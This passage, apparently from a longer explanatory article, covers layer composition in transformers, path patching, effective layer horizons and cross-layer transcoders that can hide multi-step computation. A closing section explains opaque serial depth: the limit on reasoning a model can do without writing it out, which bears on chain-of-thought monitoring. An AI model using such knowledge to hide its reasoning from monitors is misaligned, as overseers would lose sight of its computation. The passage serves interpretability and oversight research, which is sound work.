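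Deleting a single layer after the first, however, usually hurt performance on a set of science questions only modestly, both in the ordinary model and with hyper-connections. Attention residuals made the model sensitive to the loss of more layers. A network can evidently benefit from depth and have strong dependencies between layers even if most of its layers are individually dispensable.

### What the cheaper versions lose

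The versions that are easier to train or run at scale did not show the same benefit from depth. In the experiments by Wang and colleagues, the loss with block attention residuals was lowest at 20 layers, at 2.715, and rose to 2.730 at 32 layers. mHC performed well overall but was best at 24 layers. Its late layers were much less sensitive to swapping than those of a model with unconstrained hyper-connections.

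In the block version, the softmax gave almost no weight to the first group's running total until that group was complete, so each layer in the group mostly read the embedding again instead of the earlier layers' outputs. This affected two layers in the 16-layer model and eight in the 32-layer one, or a quarter of its depth.

In mHC, the problem seems to come from the constraint that prevents amplification. The mixing matrix in the earlier example satisfies this constraint, and it reduces the difference between the two streams by a fifth at every layer. Ignoring anything the layers add, streams that start at 4 and 2 would both be within about 0.01 of 3 after 20 layers, so they would no longer keep early results separate. Wang and colleagues measured this with the effective rank of the combined mixing matrices, which can be at most 4. It was 1.44 to 1.65 for mHC and 2.53 to 2.81 for unconstrained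 hyper-connections.

mHC therefore lowers the loss and raises benchmark scores without clear evidence that it makes layers compose more. The constraint is still useful, because unconstrained hyper-connections became unreliable in larger models. One run with 500 million parameters failed when its gradients exploded, and at 1.6 billion parameters the benefit of depth was no longer clear. Wang and colleagues suggest that the learning rate may need finer adjustment at that size. Full attention residuals still improved with depth at 1.6 billion parameters, although that is far below the size of the models in commercial use.

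### Recurrent depth

A model can also gain depth by running the same group of layers several times before producing a token, with each pass starting from the result of the previous one. This adds steps without adding parameters. Liu and colleagues, citing 2025 work by Geiping and colleagues, say this approach seems to make better use of hierarchical structure in data.

Repeating a block does not by itself make a network compose. The smooth teachers in the experiments by Liu and colleagues were recurrent networks that applied one block 128 times, yet they computed a series of small refinements. The MoEUT results from the arithmetic experiments by Csordás and colleagues are more direct evidence that recurrence helps, but a recurrent model trained on general text might use its extra passes mainly for refinement.

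## What short paths mean for tracing circuits

Researchers who trace circuits want to know which components of a model produce a behavior and how those components depend on one another. If short paths produced most of the behavior, the search would be much easier, because a network with 96 blocks has about 8 × 10²⁸ paths but only 4,657 of them go through two blocks or fewer. However, a path can look short because the tracing method has skipped some steps.

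### Path patching

Deleting a component removes every path through it, while path patching changes what the component sends along one path and leaves the others alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues used a simple form of path patching in their study of GPT-2 small. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) extended it to any set of paths.

Take a network with three components: a first block, a second block and the skip connections around them. If each path has its own copy of the input, the output is

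xₐ + f₁(x_b) + f₂(x_c + f₁(x_d))

In a normal run, all four copies are the same. With an input of 1, a first block that computes 0.5x and a second that computes max(0, x − 1), the output is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 2. Setting only x_d to 0 tests the path through both blocks. The second block then receives 1 instead of 1.5 and adds nothing, so the output falls to 1.5. Setting only x_b to 0 removes the first block's direct contribution and also gives 1.5. Deleting the first block has both effects and gives 1.

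Path patching therefore separates a block's direct effect from its effect through later blocks. It works for nonlinear blocks because the second block always receives a complete sum. But as before, the effects of the separate paths may not add up to the output.

In a language model, the changed input is usually another text. Researchers propose a list of paths that matter, feed the other text to all the remaining paths, and measure how much the result changes:

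proportion explained = 1 − (change with only the listed paths intact) / (change with none of the tested paths intact)

If the two changes are 0.2 and 0.8, the list explains 75% of the effect.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues used this score to test the standard account of induction heads in a two-layer model without MLPs. In that account, an induction head gets its queries and values straight from the token embeddings and its keys from a previous-token head. They started with these paths and added others in steps:

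| Paths allowed to matter | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| The standard account | 28.2% |
| Also paths through other first-layer heads, mostly at the same positions | 48.6% |
| Also matches on up to three recent tokens | 55.2% |
| Also paths that let one head repeat any earlier token | 73.5% |

Many of the added paths go through a first-layer head where the standard account has only a skip connection. The induction heads evidently learned to use both versions of the same information. A search that kept only the shortest route to each query and value would have found a real circuit but missed much of what these heads do.

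A list can also score well and still be incomplete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of a majority vote among identical components. With five voters, any three explain the result perfectly, although all five took part. A list can also leave out backup heads and still score well.

### The effective layer horizon

Path patching tests particular routes. Researchers can also test more broadly how far apart two layers can be and still depend on each other directly. They give each layer only the outputs of the k layers before it, instead of the whole residual stream. The effective layer horizon is the smallest k that leaves the model's behavior essentially unchanged.

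A limited horizon is plausible because the residual stream grows with depth. If its length starts at 100 and increases by 5% per layer, it reaches about 432 after 30 layers. The relative size of an early output of length 5 then falls from 5% of the stream's length to about 1.2%.

A short horizon would be evidence for serial circuits rather than a shallow ensemble. In a 48-layer model with a horizon of 10, information from the embedding could reach the last layer only by passing through at least four intermediate layers. In a shallow ensemble, late layers would work directly from the embedding or the outputs of very early layers, which requires a long horizon. The test also has to cover the final unembedding, because otherwise early layers can still contribute directly to the prediction.

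Informal tests on GPT-2 models have given mixed results. GPT-2 small showed no clear horizon. In GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, the loss fell smoothly from nearly 9 at the shortest horizons toward its normal value of 3.14, dropping most steeply at horizons between 10 and 25 layers.

This curve is hard to interpret because a longer horizon also affects fewer layers. At a horizon of 25, the lower half of the model still receives the embedding and all earlier outputs. The loss would therefore improve as the horizon grew even if every layer needed the embedding equally. A fairer test would restrict only the layers above the twentieth and compare horizons of up to 20. Cutting off the early outputs also gives later layers an unfamiliar input, so some of the increase in loss may not come from the missing information.

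Even if the horizon were short, we could not safely ignore distant connections. Csordás and colleagues found a few strong direct links between layers far apart in Llama 3.1 70B, and one such link can be essential to a circuit.

### Cross-layer transcoders and attribution graphs

Layers and attention heads do many unrelated jobs, so researchers often trace circuits between smaller units called features. A feature is a learned direction that ideally stands for one concept, such as a city or a part of speech. A transcoder is a network that learns to reproduce an MLP's output from the MLP's input. It does this using many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

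An ordinary, per-layer transcoder reproduces one MLP. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, a paper from Anthropic, let each feature contribute to the MLP outputs of its own layer and all later ones. In this cross-layer transcoder, the estimate for the MLP in layer ℓ is

ŷ_ℓ = D₁,ℓ a₁ + D₂,ℓ a₂ + … + D_ℓ,ℓ a_ℓ

where aᵢ lists the activations of the features that read from layer i, and Dᵢ,ℓ is the matrix that turns them into output for layer ℓ.

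Replacing all the MLPs with these estimates gives a more interpretable model. For an 18-layer language model, the best version predicted the same next token as the original on half of the test prompts. To study one prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add back the difference between each MLP's output and its estimate as an error term. They also freeze the attention patterns and the normalization at their values from the original run. The features' direct effects on one another are then linear, and an attribution graph can show how much each active feature contributes to later features and to the prediction.

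Ameisen and colleagues measure average path length by scaling the connections into each node to add up to 1, then weighting each path by the product of its connections. If a prediction gets 60% of its input directly from a token and 40% from a feature that depends entirely on that token, the average path length is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4. They report an average of 2.3 for cross-layer transcoders and 3.7 for per-layer ones, each with ten million features.

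Part of the difference comes from chains in which similar features activate one another in layer after layer. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph has a seven-step path made up entirely of Copenhagen features. The cross-layer graph reduces this path to features in the first layer. This is a fair summary if the later layers only strengthen the same signal, because it removes repeated refinement and keeps the steps that compute something new.

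But the per-layer graph also shows Copenhagen features activating a Denmark feature, after which the two groups reinforce each other. The cross-layer graph omits this interaction, and Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that the graph is unfaithful to the extent that the interaction occurs in the original model.

Some computations need more than one step. Suppose a feature adds up contributions from two digits and becomes active when the total passes a threshold. If it is active for 1 + 4 and for 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, because both pairs of sums use the same four contributions. Such a feature therefore cannot detect a sum of 5 directly from the separate digits. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Ameisen and colleagues found intermediate features for particular combinations, such as one number ending in 6 and another in 9. These feed into features for the sum, while parallel paths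 estimate its size.

### When a short path hides a long computation

A cross-layer transcoder can represent a model's two-step computation as two separate one-step computations. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates this in a small model with a known circuit. The model computes whether a differs from b and c differs from d. Its first layer compares the members of each pair, and its second layer checks whether both pairs differ.

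With enough pressure to use few features, the transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without any active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features worked like a lookup table for the 16 possible inputs and supplied the final answer directly. In the actual model, the second layer needs the first layer's results to produce the answer.

Training encourages this shortcut because it penalizes active features more than it penalizes writing to extra layers. Suppose a feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers. The usual penalty depends on the combined length of these vectors, which is √4 = 2. Four features that each wrote a vector of length 1 to one layer would have a total penalty of about 4. An early feature that supplies several later results therefore has a lower penalty than a chain of features, whether or not the model computes the results that way.

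In real models, the evidence is less direct because nobody knows the true circuit. One comparison used Gemma-2-2B and the text of a common software license, which the model completes with the word "sell". The cross-layer graph suggested that the model had simply memorized the text. The per-layer graph also contained general features for lists of present-tense verbs. Weakening these features changed the prediction to "selling" in the real license and shifted predictions toward forms such as "publishing" and "printing" in an invented one. This supports the per-layer account, although per-layer transcoders can also introduce steps that the model doesn't take.

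Accuracy does not show which account is right. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) reports that the two types performed very similarly when they replaced the MLPs of a vision transformer. Both worked well in the late layers and did worse when they replaced every layer for all tokens.

The number of active features in a layer is not a reliable measure of how much work it does either. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for Qwen3-8B-Base, which has 36 layers. They allowed 360 active features per token and let training distribute them across the layers. Most layers from 10 to 22 received between 12 and 14, but the last layer received only 0.9 on average. Features from earlier layers partly reproduced the last layers' outputs. A graph from this transcoder could therefore make the last layers seem to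 do almost nothing, even if their MLPs do a lot of computation.

The best way to check an attribution graph is to change a feature in the original model and see whether the effects match the graph's predictions. When Ameisen and colleagues made such changes in both the original and replacement models, the effects had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 one layer later. The errors grew substantially with each further layer, so short stretches of a graph are more trustworthy than long chains.

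Frozen attention patterns can hide steps as well. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the graph for Claude 3.5 Haiku links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out how an induction head found that position, which is the part that requires composition. Similarly, for a multiple-choice question about the end of World War II, the graph shows that the model copies the letter B but not how it recognized 1945 as the correct year.

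### Choosing ablations and limiting the search

Removing one component at a time is most misleading when several components can support the same answer. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate* (2026) reports that most cross-layer features had no effect when removed individually. On average, only about 185 features had a nonzero effect in Gemma-2-2B and 255 in Llama-3.2-1B. A method that ranked features by these effects had to order the rest at random, so its circuits stopped improving once they needed more than the features with nonzero effects. In such cases, removing suspected duplicates together, or patching the paths between them, is a better test.

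Ablation can also exaggerate a component's role by giving later layers an unnatural input. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues prompted GPT-2 small with text such as "The organization estimates that 50-", which it usually continues with another number. Adding noise to the input of one attention head reduced the probability of a number from 88.1% to 82.5%, but giving that head a different number left the probability at 88.0%. The head probably helps the model recognize that the prompt contains a number, but does much less to identify which number it is. Adding noise alone would not have distinguished these two roles.

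Searching only short paths is reasonable for finding which components write the answer into the residual stream. It can also be enough for a narrow behavior if the chosen paths explain nearly all of the effect on new examples, including rare ones. *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs* (Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues, 2026) found that a small part of a model, mostly in the early layers, can reproduce the most likely part of its output distribution. This makes limited searches promising for explaining a model's top predictions, although a circuit with few components can still contain long paths.

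The same network can use short and long circuits at different stages of training. Gibson and colleagues traced their two-layer transformers by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average. Early in training, the first attention sublayer counted how often each state had occurred, and the first MLP turned the counts into a prediction. A search for short paths would have found this whole circuit but missed most of the later memorization circuit, which needs both attention sublayers and both MLPs.

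Short-path searches are risky when a task requires combining facts, when attention has to find the relevant position, or when the answer depends on an intermediate result. Researchers then need to trace what determines a component's queries and keys as well as what it adds to the output.

### Models with several streams

Many interpretation tools assume that each position has a single residual stream in which every addition keeps its original size. Hyper-connections, which the DeepSeek-V4 models use in a constrained form, break this assumption because they mix several streams at every layer.

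Suppose a layer adds 5 to the first of two streams, and the next layer mixes one tenth of each stream into the other. The 5 is now split into 4.5 in the first stream and 0.5 in the second. A later layer that reads only the first stream receives 4.5, while one that averages the two receives 2.5. The virtual weight between two layers must therefore include all the mixing between them. If the mixing depends on the input, the virtual weight changes from token to token.

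Other tools also need new definitions. Direct logit attribution has to follow each addition through the remaining mixing steps. The logit lens needs a rule for combining the streams partway through the model. Deleting a layer can mean removing only what it adds or also removing its mixing step, and these experiments test different things.

Anyone training a transcoder faces the same choice of what it should read and where it should write. *DifFRACT* (2026) trains separate transcoders for the two streams of an image generator, one for the image and one for the text. But in hyper-connections, all the streams belong to the same token and constantly exchange information, so separate transcoders could split one feature into several pieces.

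### The limit on unwritten reasoning

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can compute, even when attention carries information between positions. Layer 20 can use what layer 19 computed at an earlier position, but each such step still moves up one layer.

Writing out intermediate results lets a model take more dependent steps than fit in one pass, because each new token enters the model again at the first layer. If a model can take ten dependent steps in one pass, a calculation with 50 such steps needs at least five passes, and the model has to write down an intermediate result after each of the first four. Sufficiently long serial reasoning therefore has to pass through the model's written chain of thought, which is one reason researchers monitor it.

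Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turned this argument into a measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest computation a model can do without an interpretable intermediate step. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, proposed a specific rule for what counts as interpretable. Roughly, a step counts if it produces text or similar output and the model learned to produce that output by imitating human-made material. For a standard transformer, they estimate the depth as

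L × (4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17)

where L is the number of layers, d the width of the residual stream and S the length of the text in tokens, with both logarithms rounded up. The logarithms come from addition. A computer can add eight numbers in three rounds by adding pairs, then pairs of the results, and so on.

An 80-layer model with a width of 8,192 that processes a text of 131,072 tokens has a depth of 80 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 6,880. Doubling the number of layers doubles the depth, but doubling the width raises it by only about 5%. Sheffield and colleagues found that depth has grown slowly in open models in recent years, and that no open model with written reasoning exceeds 17,000.

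Other designs could raise the limit much faster. A model with latent reasoning passes an internal vector, instead of a written token, from one step to the next. With 100 such steps, the model in the example would have a depth of 688,000. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers repeatedly, multiplies its depth by the number of loops.

The result can depend heavily on what counts as readable. DiffusionGemma, a Google model, revises a block of tokens over several rounds instead of writing them one at a time. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the upper bound on its depth at 28.6 times that of the corresponding Gemma 4 model if the intermediate rounds count as unreadable, but only 1.1 times if they count as readable.

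The measure has become relevant to the newest commercial models. Sheffield and colleagues note that the written reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is substantially harder to monitor than that of earlier OpenAI models. Some reports suggest that Astra is a looped transformer. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. Sheffield and colleagues say that greater depth may contribute to the difficulty, but that the cause is unclear.

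Serial depth is an upper limit set by the architecture, so it does not show how much of that depth a trained model uses. Training can also improve a model's unwritten reasoning without changing the limit. Sheffield and colleagues therefore recommend reporting serial depth alongside direct tests of what models can do without writing out their reasoning, and of how well people can monitor the reasoning that models do write.
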